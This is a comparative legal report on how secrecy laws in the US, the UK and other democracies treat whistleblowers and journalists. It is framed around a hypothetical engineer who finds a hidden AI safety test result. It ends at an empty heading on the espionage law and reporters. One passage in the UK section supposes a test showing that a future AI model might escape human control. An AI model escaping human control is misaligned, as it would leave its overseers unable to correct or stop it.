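# Secrecy law and press freedom in the UK and other democracies

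## What does a secrecy law forbid, and how can a warning still get out?

Secrecy laws let a state keep certain information from the public and punish people who reveal it. Every democracy has some, and the basic reason is not controversial, because an enemy who learns the range of a radar or the name of an informant can do real harm. But the same laws can hide a crime, a blunder or a danger from the voters and legislators who would want to stop it. Democracies differ over whom they punish, what the accused may argue in court, and what a newspaper may do with a leaked document. The United Kingdom, Australia, France, Germany, Israel and Japan each have their own rules, which are usually compared with those of the United States.

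The differences could matter a lot for a national AI program, meaning the development or testing of advanced AI that a state runs, funds or places under secrecy rules, in public bodies or companies. Suppose an engineer on such a program learns that a test has shown a serious danger, but officials have classified the result and kept it from parliament. She considers telling an official body or a reporter. The risk she would take depends on a few legal concepts that all seven countries share under various names.

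### Offences and defences

*Classified information* is information that a government has formally marked as needing protection, usually at levels such as SECRET and TOP SECRET. For example, a defence ministry might mark a report about gaps in its air defences as SECRET. To see classified information, a person normally needs a *security clearance*, which is official approval after vetting.

A *leak offence* is the crime of disclosing official information without permission. Prosecutors need not prove that the leaker helped a foreign state, so a clerk who emails a classified purchasing file to a newspaper can commit one. An *espionage offence* is the crime of obtaining or disclosing protected information for a foreign power or to its benefit, as when an officer sells submarine plans to an embassy. A loosely worded espionage law can also apply to someone who only meant to inform the public,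 because publishing information makes it available to foreign governments too.

An *authorised disclosure* is not a crime. This means one made with official approval or to someone the law allows to receive it, such as an inspector named in a statute.

Some countries narrow the leak offence with a *damage test*, under which a disclosure is criminal only if it caused, or was likely to cause, a specified harm. If the clerk's purchasing file revealed only the price of office chairs, the prosecution would fail. A *public interest defence* acquits a person whose disclosure served the public more than it harmed, so an analyst who exposed illegal phone tapping could go free even though she had damaged an intelligence operation. The engineer's test result may well give a rival state useful information about what the system can do. In that case a damage test would not help her, but a public interest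 defence still might.

Last, someone who is not an official makes an *onward disclosure* by publishing leaked information or passing it on, as a newspaper does when it prints the analyst's documents. Only some laws punish this. What the engineer and her reporter face therefore depends largely on four facts about a country's law: whether a leak is a crime without proof of damage, the maximum penalty, whether the source has a public interest defence, and whether prosecutors can charge the journalist.

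### Six warning channels

A warning channel is any route by which knowledge of a danger can pass from insiders to people who can act on it. In principle, the engineer has six such channels, and the law can restrict or close each one.

1. Her superiors. Telling a manager who holds the right clearance is normally lawful. Secrecy rules can still confine her to a very short list of people, and managers can end the matter by ignoring the report or by withdrawing the clearance on which her job depends. The channel is worth little if the same managers buried the result.
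2. An inspector or ombudsman, meaning an official outside her chain of command who investigates complaints. A legislature can leave defence and intelligence work out of the inspector's remit, deny the inspector access to classified files, or protect civil servants but not the staff of contractors. How national bodies receive reports from insiders varies widely.
3. A parliamentary committee. The law can let ministers decide what the committee sees, and can make it an offence to brief a member who lacks clearance. Members who do learn the secret may themselves owe a duty of silence, in which case the warning reaches parliament and stops there.
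4. A court. She could ask a judge to rule that the concealment is unlawful, or raise the danger at her own trial. Rules on who may sue can keep her out of the first kind of case, and closed hearings can keep the public out of both.
5. A journalist at home. A leak offence threatens the source and a ban on onward disclosure threatens the reporter. The state may also seek *prior restraint*, a court order or official power that stops publication before it happens. And it may look for the source in phone records and notebooks unless there is effective *source protection*, the legal shield against forcing journalists to reveal, or the state secretly finding out, who gave them information.
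6. A publisher abroad. Courts at home will find it hard to stop a foreign website. The government can still prosecute the source, extend its secrecy law to acts outside its territory, request extradition, or treat the handover to foreigners as espionage.

Trying discreet channels before going public matters legally as well as practically. Someone who tried them without success has a stronger argument for going public, at least before judges who will consider her reasons.

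### The European standard, from Guja to Halet

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The United Kingdom, France and Germany are parties to the Convention, and the other four countries are not. Article 10 protects freedom of expression but permits restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society", including for national security.

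The law on insiders who break a duty of secrecy starts with the European Court of Human Rights' *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, who ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office, lost his job for giving the press two documents that showed a senior politician interfering in criminal proceedings. The Court held unanimously that Moldova had violated Article 10 and awarded him 10,000 euros plus costs. The office then dismissed him again, and in 2018 the Court found a second violation, according to its registry's summary, *Article 10 Whistle-blowing* (2026).

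The *Guja* judges set out six criteria for deciding whether a state may punish such a disclosure:

- the channels that the person used, and whether more discreet ones were available;
- the authenticity of the information;
- the person's good faith;
- the public interest in the information;
- the detriment that the disclosure caused;
- the severity of the sanction.

The judges weigh all six criteria together, and none ranks above the others. They expect a person to go first to a superior or another competent authority, and to the public only as a last resort. They make exceptions where the internal route is unreliable, where retaliation is likely, or where the information concerns the employer's core activity. A person who took care to check the information's authenticity does not lose protection for an honest mistake. To assess good faith, the judges look for money, grudges and other private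 motives. A British prison officer who sold information to a journalist lost his case in 2021.

The closest precedent for the engineer comes from Romania. The European Court of Human Rights' *Whistleblowers and freedom to impart and to receive information* (2024), a factsheet on the case law, describes how an employee of the Romanian Intelligence Service played recordings of tapped calls by journalists and politicians at a press conference. The material was "top secret", and a Romanian court convicted him. In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the European Court found a violation, so a "top secret" marking does not settle a case there. It counted in his favour that there was no official procedure for reporting the tapping, that the irregularities concerned his own superiors, and that he had first approached a member of the parliamentary commission that supervised the service.

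A whistleblower can lose even when the warning concerns public safety. In *Bathellier v. France* (2010), an employee of the French energy company EDF-GDF lost his job after writing to the prefect, the state's local representative, rather than to the press, about decaying electricity networks and the risk to the public. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint as manifestly ill-founded. It found that he had exaggerated, included personal remarks, and not explained why he bypassed his superiors.

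The European Court of Human Rights revised its test in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, and in late 2012 he gave a journalist sixteen confidential documents, mostly tax returns of multinational companies. They became part of the "Luxleaks" revelations about Luxembourg's tax deals. Luxembourg prosecuted Halet, a colleague and the journalist. A court acquitted the journalist because he had taken no part in the breach of secrecy, but Halet received a criminal fine of 1,000 euros. The Grand Chamber held, by twelve votes to five, that even this small penalty violated Article 10.

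Two of the refinements bear on state secrets. Judges now weigh all the harmful effects of a disclosure, whereas *Guja* considered only harm to the employer. They also grade the public interest in the disclosure, which is strongest when the information reveals unlawful acts, weaker when it reveals lawful but reprehensible conduct, and weakest when the matter only causes debate about whether the public has been harmed. If officials broke a legal duty by hiding the test from parliament, the engineer's disclosure ranks near the top. If no law required them to report it, she may have to argue that silence about a grave danger is reprehensible. I expect a government would reply that the result reveals what the system can do. The judgment leaves room for that reply, because judges must consider the interests that a secrecy duty protects, including national security, and breaking such a duty "may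 legitimately amount to a criminal offence". But the judgment also recognises that the public interest in a disclosure can extend to other states and their citizens, which helps her because the danger from an advanced AI system presumably would too.

The standard also has a practical weakness because courts apply it only after the disclosure. Halet handed over his documents in 2012 and won in 2023. Because the judges decline to define a whistleblower and decide case by case, nobody in the engineer's position can know beforehand whether she qualifies. Verfassungsblog's *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023), a commentary published nine days after the ruling, criticised the 2008 test for not meeting whistleblowers' needs and concluded that the Court had still fallen short.

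### The Tshwane Principles

The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013) propose a more generous model. They are better known as the Tshwane Principles, after the South African municipality where the drafters finished them. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres wrote them after consulting more than 500 experts from over 70 countries.

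Under the Principles, a government may withhold information only if disclosure poses "a real and identifiable risk of significant harm" to a legitimate national security interest and that risk outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Sparing officials embarrassment is not a legitimate interest. The Principles also list categories of wrongdoing that public personnel should be free to report, whatever the classification of the information. These categories include dangers to public health and safety, and they cover wrongdoing that has not happened yet but is likely to. "Public personnel" includes contractors, so the engineer would count even if a private company employed her.

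The Tshwane Principles ask less of a whistleblower than the Strasbourg judges do on two points. Her motive is irrelevant unless she knowingly tells an untruth, and she may go straight to an independent oversight body without trying her superiors. She may tell the public only if she has reported internally or to an oversight body without a proper response, reasonably fears retaliation or the destruction of evidence, has no such body to turn to, or is revealing a serious and imminent risk to life, health, safety or the environment. She must also disclose no more than is reasonably necessary, and reasonably believe that the benefit outweighs the harm. If she meets these conditions, she should not be prosecuted. If she misses one, she should still have a public interest defence.

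Under the Principles, oversight bodies should also have access to all the information they need, regardless of its classification, and a duty of secrecy should never prevent an employee from informing them. The legislature should have the power to publish information that the executive wants to withhold.

The drafters "recommend" that governments adopt the Principles, but no treaty or court makes them binding on any state. An accused engineer could cite them to a judge as evidence of good practice, but she could not rely on them to override a statute that makes her disclosure a crime.

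### Why press freedom ranks are a poor guide

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation in Paris, ranks 180 countries and territories each year. RSF's *Rangliste der Pressefreiheit 2026* (2026), the full table for the latest edition, ranks the seven countries as follows.

| Country | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Germany | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 18 |
| France | 25 |
| Australia | 33 |
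| Japan | 62 |
| United States | 64 |
| Israel | 116 |

The RSF ranking does not show that a secret danger is more likely to come out in any of the first five countries than in the United States. RSF defines press freedom as the ability of journalists to select, produce and disseminate news in the public interest, as reproduced by The Communication Initiative. The engineer is not a journalist, and a country could leave reporters entirely free to publish while imprisoning every official who talks to them.

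The law is also only one of five equally weighted indicators in the index, alongside political, economic, sociocultural and security indicators, as WBOC (2026) reported. A country that lost twenty points on the legal indicator would lose four overall. Switzerland ranks 8th in the index but would rank 18th on the legal indicator alone, according to RSF (2026). The legal indicator also covers much besides state secrets, such as abusive lawsuits against reporters.

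The reasons for particular ranks support the same conclusion. RSF (2026) attributed the United States' seven-place fall in the 2026 results to President Trump's attacks on the press, the detention and later deportation of a Salvadoran journalist, and deep cuts at the agency that funds Voice of America. These reasons reveal little about what happens to an official who discloses a classified test. The Daily Aus' *Press freedom has fallen to its lowest level in 25 years* (2026) reported that the concentration of media ownership was a key concern in Australia, which fell four places. Japan ranks two places above the United States, although RSF criticises Japan's state secrets law by name. Germany ranks highest of the seven, yet Euronews (2026) reported that RSF considers German national security laws to be in breach of the European Union's rules on protecting journalists and their sources.

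## What does United States law permit?

The United States has no general law against revealing official secrets. Prosecutors mostly use the Espionage Act instead, which Congress passed in 1917, two months after the country entered the First World War and decades before the modern classification system existed. Courts have protected people who publish secrets far better than people who leak them.

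### The Espionage Act

Most leak prosecutions rest on section 793 of the federal criminal code, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*. Its first subsection covers spying as people usually understand it, making it a crime to obtain defence information with "intent or reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

Two later subsections of section 793 cover leaks that involve no spy. Subsection (d) applies to people who lawfully hold national defence information, such as officials and contractors, and makes it a crime to give it wilfully to anyone not entitled to receive it. Subsection (e) applies the same rule to people who hold the information without permission, and also makes it a crime for them to keep it. Its wording is not limited to officials, so it can cover a reporter with a leaked file.

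Each count carries a maximum of ten years in prison, as the Justice Department noted when it indicted a contractor in January 2026. Prosecutors can bring a separate count for each document. Section 794, which covers delivering secrets to a foreign government, allows life imprisonment or death.

Prosecutors need not prove that a leak did any damage. If the accused passed on information rather than a document, prosecutors must show that the accused had reason to believe it could be used either to injure the United States or to benefit a foreign nation. Judges also require that the government kept the information closely guarded, and some have required that its disclosure be potentially damaging. This last requirement is a weak damage test and would probably not help the engineer.

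The Act contains no public interest defence, and judges have refused to create one. They read "wilfully" to mean that the accused knew the disclosure was unlawful, so a good motive is irrelevant to guilt, and judges usually keep evidence of it from the jury. In 1973 Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War known as the Pentagon Papers, tried to tell his jury why he had copied it, and the judge stopped him. The judge later dismissed the case because of government misconduct. Constitutional arguments have also failed. Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, gave a British magazine satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction. In *United States v. Morison* (1988), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction and held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the press, did not excuse him.

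Motive can still affect the sentence, though not reliably. Reality Winner, a contractor at the National Security Agency, sent a news site one classified report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. She received 63 months in prison in 2018. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst who leaked documents on drone killings and told the judge that he had acted from conscience, received 45 months in 2021. Both pleaded guilty. Most Espionage Act cases end in guilty pleas, as The Dissenter's *CIA Analyst's Plea Deal Adds Further Intrigue To Espionage Act Prosecution* observed, which is one reason appeal courts seldom revisit the law on motive.

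John Bolton, a former national security adviser to President Trump, sent classified information to relatives. A judge sentenced him to six months in prison in December 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison* (2026). The Justice Department announced that his plea agreement resolved eighteen counts, capped his prison term at 60 months and included a $2.25 million fine. Winner, who leaked one document to inform the public, received a sentence more than ten times as long. The cases differ in many ways, but the gap suggests that the engineer could not reliably predict her own sentence.

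### What the First Amendment gives the publisher

United States law protects publishers most strongly against prior restraint. In June 1971 the Nixon administration obtained a court order that halted the *New York Times*'s series on the Pentagon Papers. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court voted six to three to let publication resume, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order. All nine justices wrote separately, so the case produced no single test. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed a restraint only where publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Justice Byron White voted for the newspapers but warned that the government might be able to prosecute them afterwards.

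The ban is not absolute, and the main exception is closely relevant to AI. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design even when a private person works it out. The order lasted about six months, until others published similar material and the government dropped the case. No equivalent statute covers AI. But if the engineer's documents explained how to build a dangerous system, rather than only showing that officials had hidden a danger, the government could cite the case as precedent.

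*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) deals with punishment after publication. An unknown person illegally recorded a mobile phone call between two teachers' union negotiators, and a radio host broadcast it. The Supreme Court held, again by six votes to three, that the law could not punish him for broadcasting truthful information on a matter of public concern when he had played no part in the interception. Two of the six justices joined on narrow grounds, stressing that the call included a threat of violence. The case involved a private conversation, not defence secrets, and it leaves a reporter open to prosecution if prosecutors can show that she helped her source break the law.

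US prosecutors charged Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, which published American military and diplomatic files from 2010 onwards. Seventeen of the eighteen counts were under the Espionage Act, and a few concerned publication alone. In June 2024 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information. The judge sentenced him to the 62 months he had already spent in a British prison.

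The plea showed that the government is willing to use the Act against a publisher and can secure a conviction for conduct that includes encouraging a source to hand over secrets, which many national security reporters do. It did not settle whether such a prosecution is constitutional, because a guilty plea does not bind other courts and no American appeal court ruled on the question. Assange told the judge he had believed the First Amendment protected him, but accepted that he would have struggled to win on that argument.

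The Act's wording allows prosecutors to charge a journalist, but nobody knows whether the charge would survive in court. No court has convicted a reporter from an established news organisation under section 793 for publishing a secret. Prosecutors have held back partly for political reasons, and their restraint may be weakening. *The Leak Investigations Will Continue Until Morale Improves* (Gosztola, 2026) recounts a report in *The Atlantic* that Justice Department officials had discussed using arrests to clamp down on leaks.

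### Reporters' records and the search of January 2026

The government usually seeks to question reporters as witnesses rather than prosecute them. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying to a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring serious federal charges. Nearly every state has some form of shield law or court-made privilege for reporters, but these do not bind federal prosecutors in leak cases, and Congress has never passed a federal shield law. The House of Representatives passed one, the PRESS Act, without opposition in January 2024, but it died in the Senate. The Supreme Court is now considering whether to protect a reporter's privilege, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Don't cave to Carr*.

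Reporters have had to rely on the Justice Department's own rules instead of a statute. The rules date from the Nixon years, and each administration can rewrite them. Under President Biden, the department barred prosecutors from seizing the records of journalists engaged in newsgathering, with narrow exceptions. Attorney General Pam Bondi reversed that policy in April 2025 but said prosecutors would use such measures only as a last resort, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter's home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026). The current rules still describe subpoenas and search warrants against journalists as extraordinary measures, but reporters cannot sue to enforce the rules.

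On 14 January 2026, FBI agents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter who covered the federal workforce. They took her phone, two laptops, a portable drive, a recorder and a watch. Their suspect was Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor with a top secret clearance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), the FBI had already found five times when he opened classified material that then appeared in articles she wrote or co-wrote. The two had used Signal, an encrypted service, and set their messages to delete after a day.

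The devices held far more than his messages. Natanson had dealt with over 1,200 confidential sources in more than 120 agencies and their branches. The magistrate judge, William Porter, had rejected earlier versions of the warrant as too broad. He later learned that prosecutors had not mentioned the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which sharply limits searches for journalists' work material. In February he refused to let a government team search the devices, writing that this would leave "the government's fox in charge of the Washington Post's henhouse" (quoted by the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker). He ruled that the court would search them itself and return whatever the warrant did not cover.

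Judge Anthony Trenga upheld that decision in May. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia held that the 1980 Act barred the government from searching the protected material among the files, and suggested that taking all of a reporter's unpublished work amounts to a prior restraint. But the Act makes an exception for journalists whom the government has probable cause to suspect of a crime, which can include receiving or possessing defence information. Prosecutors did not claim that Natanson was a suspect, although a bolder department could do so by relying on the wording of section 793(e). The court's review began on 18 May, and by 26 May Porter (2026) had cleared only the recorder and its memory card for return.

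A higher court ruled similarly in November. Prosecutors investigating an article about a top secret military operation had obtained an order for several journalists' LinkedIn records covering eighteen months, during which the journalists worked on nearly 1,000 stories. Kunzelman (2026) reported in *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications* that the federal appeals court for the region that includes Virginia and Maryland unanimously found the order too broad. The judges declined to cancel it and instead told the lower court to narrow it. In *Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation* (2026), the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press called the ruling "a big deal" and expected lawyers to cite it for years.

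It matters a great deal for a reporter's other sources. It helps the engineer much less, because both decisions leave prosecutors free to seek the records that concern the suspected leaker. The same appeals court held in 2013 that a reporter could not refuse to testify about his source in a criminal leak case. Investigators may not even need the reporter. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor, and accused him of repeatedly opening intelligence reports outside his duties and sharing information with a journalist, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). In an AI program with few cleared staff, investigators could use access logs to identify the engineer within days.

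The rules may soon loosen further. In June 2026 the department issued and then withdrew grand jury subpoenas to reporters at the *Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* (Richer and Tucker, 2026, *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say*). On 1 December it sent the White House a draft policy on obtaining journalists' records and on "questioning, arresting, or charging" them. The text is not public. In *DOJ may make its media policy even worse*, the Freedom of the Press Foundation says it expects the policy to make such steps easier and wants the next Congress to pass the PRESS Act.

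### Inspectors general and Congress

Intelligence staff and contractors have a lawful route under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. It works in steps:

1. The employee reports an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog.
2. The inspector general has fourteen days to decide whether the report appears credible.
3. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress.
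4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may contact the committees directly, but must first notify the agency and follow its instructions on how to do so securely.

An urgent concern includes a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity that involves classified information, but not a difference of opinion on public policy. A dangerous test result could qualify as a serious problem, especially if officials lied to Congress about it. An agency could also call the dispute a policy disagreement about how much risk to accept.

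The route failed at the third step in 2019. An intelligence officer reported that President Trump was pressing Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden, and the inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Congress received it about three weeks late, and only after the inspector general told the committees it existed. Trump dismissed that inspector general in 2020, and in January 2025 he dismissed about seventeen others, including the Pentagon's.

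Protection against reprisals is also weak. The law forbids agencies to punish intelligence staff for using the route, but complaints about reprisals stay largely within the executive branch, and courts are very reluctant to review the loss of a security clearance. A separate statute gives staff of ordinary defence contractors better protection when they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to Congress or an inspector general. That statute excludes work for intelligence agencies, so the engineer's rights could depend on which agency signed the contract.

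If a warning does reach Congress, the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say about it in legislative proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel used that protection in 1971, when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing and placed thousands of pages in the public record. A member who did the same today could be disciplined by colleagues but not prosecuted.

### Whistleblower laws for AI companies

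Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would forbid companies to retaliate against staff or contractors who tell their employer, a regulator or Congress about a breach of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. A worker who lost her job could complain to the Labor Department and later sue. Neither chamber had voted on the bill by the end of 2025, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The bill would not solve the engineer's main problem, because it concerns retaliation by employers and offers no defence to a charge under section 793.

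California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects some staff at companies that train the largest AI models. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer with other duties may fall outside it. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act about a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The law does not list journalists among the recipients. The largest companies must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports.

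SB 53 does not provide a lawful way to disclose classified information either. A state cannot authorise what federal secrecy law forbids, so an engineer who took a classified test result to California's attorney general could still face prosecution. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", which could exclude much of a national AI program even where no classified information is involved.

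## What do the UK's official secrets laws make a crime?

The United Kingdom punishes leaking and spying under separate statutes. The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers leaks by officials and the publication of what they leak, while the National Security Act 2023 covers work for foreign powers. For most of the twentieth century the Official Secrets Act 1911 dealt with both, and its failures led to much of the present law.

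### Section 2 and the Ponting jury

Section 2 of the 1911 Act made it a crime for civil servants and government contractors to disclose without permission anything they had learned at work. In theory this covered the number of cups of tea a department drank each week or the details of a minister's new carpet, according to the online material for *McNae's*, Oxford University Press's law textbook for journalists. Receiving such information was also a crime. In the House of Lords case *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002), Lord Bingham recalled that Parliament had passed the Act in great haste and that section 2 was hard to enforce because it was too broad. An official committee under Lord Franks reported on alternatives in 1972, but Parliament did not replace the section until 1989.

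By then juries had refused to convict in several cases. The most famous defendant was Clive Ponting, a senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence. He believed that ministers were misleading parliament about the sinking of the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* in the 1982 Falklands War, so he sent documents about it to a member of parliament. Section 2 allowed an official to tell someone whom it was his duty to tell "in the interest of the State", and Ponting argued that he had done this. The judge told the jury that the interests of the state were whatever the government of the day said they were. This left Ponting almost no defence, but the jury acquitted him in February 1985.

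After the acquittal, ministers could not count on section 2 to deter or punish leaks. The 1989 Act protects a much narrower range of information. But it also dropped the words Ponting had relied on, and Parliament chose not to replace them with a public interest defence.

### The Official Secrets Act 1989

Under the 1989 Act, a leak by a member of the intelligence services is a crime without proof of damage. For most other officials and contractors, prosecutors must prove that the disclosure did damage or was likely to. The maximum penalty is two years in prison for each offence, compared with ten in the United States. Leakers have no public interest defence. Prosecutors can also charge journalists, but in most cases they must prove that the disclosure was damaging and that the journalist had reason to expect this.

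| Section | Who can commit the offence | Information | Must prosecutors prove damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1(1) | Intelligence staff, and others whom a minister has notified | Security or intelligence | No |
| 1(3) | Other officials and contractors | Security or intelligence | Yes, to the work of the intelligence services |
| 2 | Officials and contractors | Defence | Yes, to the armed forces or to British interests or citizens abroad |
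| 3 | Officials and contractors | International relations, and confidential material from other states | Yes, to British interests or citizens abroad |
| 4 | Officials and contractors | Material likely to lead to crime or hinder policing, and material from phone tapping and similar powers | Only the effect on crime or policing, and nothing for phone tapping |
| 5 | Anyone who receives a leak | All of the above | Yes, except for section 4 material |

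Leaking information marked SECRET is not automatically a crime under the Act, because the subject of the information also matters. If the engineer's program belonged to a civilian science ministry and had no link to defence, intelligence or foreign relations, she might lose her job for leaking the test result without committing a crime under the Act. Section 4 could still apply if the result was likely to help someone commit an offence, for example by showing how to make the system assist with a cyberattack. An engineer at a private company that supplies nothing to the government is not a "government contractor". In practice, though, a secret program would probably have some military or intelligence purpose, and section 2 expressly covers research on military equipment.

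Ministers can also move people into the strictest category. If a contractor's work is connected with the intelligence services, a minister can serve her with a written notice that places her under section 1(1) for five years, and can renew it. She then commits an offence if she discloses anything about security or intelligence that she learned in that work, even if the disclosure is harmless. A false statement also counts if she presents it as a genuine disclosure.

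The damage test gives everyone else less protection than it appears to. Prosecutors need only show that the engineer's disclosure was likely to cause harm, not that it did. For security and intelligence material, they need only show that her document belongs to a class of information whose disclosure would be likely to damage the work of the intelligence services. Safety tests of those services' AI systems could be such a class. If another state supplied the material in confidence, its confidentiality alone may be enough to establish likely damage.

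The engineer would have a defence if she neither knew nor had reasonable cause to believe that her disclosure would be damaging. The Act's wording requires the accused to prove this. But in 2007 the Court of Appeal interpreted the equivalent defences in sections 2 and 3 to mean that once the accused produces some evidence for the defence, prosecutors must disprove it.

Section 7 defines authorised disclosure narrowly. A civil servant may disclose protected information only in accordance with her official duty. A government contractor may disclose it only with official authorisation, or for the work she was hired to do if she breaches no official restriction. Ordinary members of parliament are not on the Act's list of Crown servants, so an official who passed documents to one today, as Ponting did, would need permission first. Even talking to a lawyer can be a problem. The Law Commission's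 *Protection of Official Data* (2017), a consultation paper by the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, listed access to legal advice among the difficulties with the Act.

Under section 5, which covers onward disclosure, a journalist commits an offence by publishing a leak if she knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that the Act protects the information and that an official or contractor disclosed it without authority. Receiving the leak is not itself an offence under section 5, as it was under the old section 2. For intelligence, defence and diplomatic material, prosecutors must also prove that publication was damaging and that she had reason to believe it would be. They need not prove damage if the material reached her through an espionage offence under the 2023 Act. Officials can also order her to return a document, and refusal carries up to three months in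 prison.

The Act applies to British citizens and Crown servants abroad, so the engineer would be equally liable if she flew to another country before she spoke. A foreign editor who published her material outside British territory would generally commit no offence under the Act.

The Attorney General, who is a member of the government, must consent to almost all prosecutions under the official secrets laws in England and Wales. The Director of Public Prosecutions decides instead in cases involving the crime and policing material in section 4. Judges can exclude the public from a trial where national security requires it, but not from the sentencing.

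### Shayler and the absolute duty

David Shayler was an officer of MI5, the domestic security service, from 1991 to 1996. He gave about 29 documents to *The Mail on Sunday*, which published articles in August 1997 based on his disclosures. The prosecution alleged that the paper had paid him a substantial sum. He claimed, among other things, that the government kept secret files on Labour politicians, that MI5 had failed to act on advance knowledge of an attack on the Israeli embassy, and that officers of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had plotted to kill the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi. He left for France, which refused to extradite him. He returned voluntarily in 2000, saying he wanted a jury to judge him.

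Shayler argued that he had acted in the public interest and that, if the 1989 Act ruled out that argument, it breached Article 10 of the European Convention. Two lower courts rejected both arguments before trial. In March 2002 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, unanimously agreed with the lower courts.

According to Casemine's digest *Shayler, R v*, the Lords held that Parliament's wording left no room for a public interest defence, so they could not read one in. They accepted that the Act restricted free expression, but found a strong need for the restriction because a single disclosure from inside an intelligence service could expose agents, alert hostile states and discourage allies from sharing information. They found the restriction proportionate because it was not a complete ban. A former officer could take concerns to certain officials or ask for authorisation to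 tell others, and could ask a court to review a refusal. The Attorney General's control over prosecutions was a further safeguard.

Shayler's lawyers argued that these routes failed in practice because internal complaints achieved nothing and a person who challenged a refusal in court could not reveal the material the challenge depended on. The Lords answered that judges now examined such decisions rigorously and could use special procedures for secret evidence, including security-cleared lawyers.

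That answer explains how a judge could see the material, but it is less convincing on whether the public would learn of a danger. The engineer would have to send her request to the organisation that had hidden the test result, wait for a refusal, and then persuade a judge to overrule it. British judges traditionally give great weight to ministers' views on national security, and if the judge upheld the refusal, the engineer would have to stay silent. Closed proceedings could also take months, which might be too long if the program was about to deploy the system.

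The Lords also decided *Shayler* six years before the European Court of Human Rights set out its *Guja* criteria and eleven years before it sided with the Romanian intelligence employee in *Bucur*. A defendant today could argue that the absolute duty no longer meets the European standard where the official routes are ineffective. She would struggle to win at trial because the judge must follow *Shayler*. A higher court could declare the Act incompatible with the Convention, but that would not in itself make her innocent.

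A defendant could in theory also argue that they broke the law to prevent imminent death or serious injury, which the common law sometimes accepts as an excuse. The Court of Appeal thought a former intelligence officer might rely on this defence, and the Lords left the question open because Shayler's allegations fell far short of this standard. An engineer who knew that a particular system was about to endanger particular people would have a better case than Shayler did. A test result suggesting that a future model might escape human control probably would not be specific or imminent enough.

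The law is slightly less certain for journalists. The Lords considered only sections 1 and 4, so a reporter charged under section 5 could still ask a court to recognise a public interest argument, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Official secrets and the powerful disinfectant* (2011) pointed out.

### Espionage under the National Security Act 2023

The 2023 Act repealed the espionage provisions of the 1911 Act, under which the maximum penalty was fourteen years. Its main offence, in section 1, has applied since December 2023 and carries up to life imprisonment. Prosecutors must prove three things:

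- The accused obtained, copied, kept or disclosed *protected information*. This means anything to which access is restricted to protect the safety or interests of the United Kingdom, or would reasonably be expected to be.
- The accused acted for a purpose that she knew, or ought reasonably to have known from other facts she knew, was prejudicial to those interests.
- Her conduct met the *foreign power condition*. It does so if she acted for or on behalf of a foreign power, or intended to benefit one.

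Prosecutors do not have to prove actual harm. The barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row noted that the Act does not define the "safety or interests" of the country, although parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had advised that it should. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for the Act, expects courts to follow an older ruling that this phrase means the aims of state policy as ministers determine them. Ponting's jury was given a similar direction and ignored it.

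The foreign power condition is therefore the main difference between a leaker and a spy, and it covers allies as well as enemies. The 1911 Act used the word "enemy", which caused difficulty in September 2025, when prosecutors dropped charges against two men accused of passing information to China. Under the 2023 Act, a foreign power is any foreign government, its agencies or its ruling party. If the engineer took her test result to an AI safety agency in Washington or Paris, she could meet the condition by working with that agency or intending to help it. She would then risk life imprisonment if a court found her purpose prejudicial to British interests, whereas she would normally risk up to two years in prison for giving the same document to a London newspaper.

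It is a separate offence, carrying up to fourteen years in prison, for someone to disclose a trade secret without authority if they also meet the foreign power condition. Prosecutors need not show that the person's purpose was prejudicial to the country. This offence could matter if a company develops the system.

### Could the espionage law reach a reporter?

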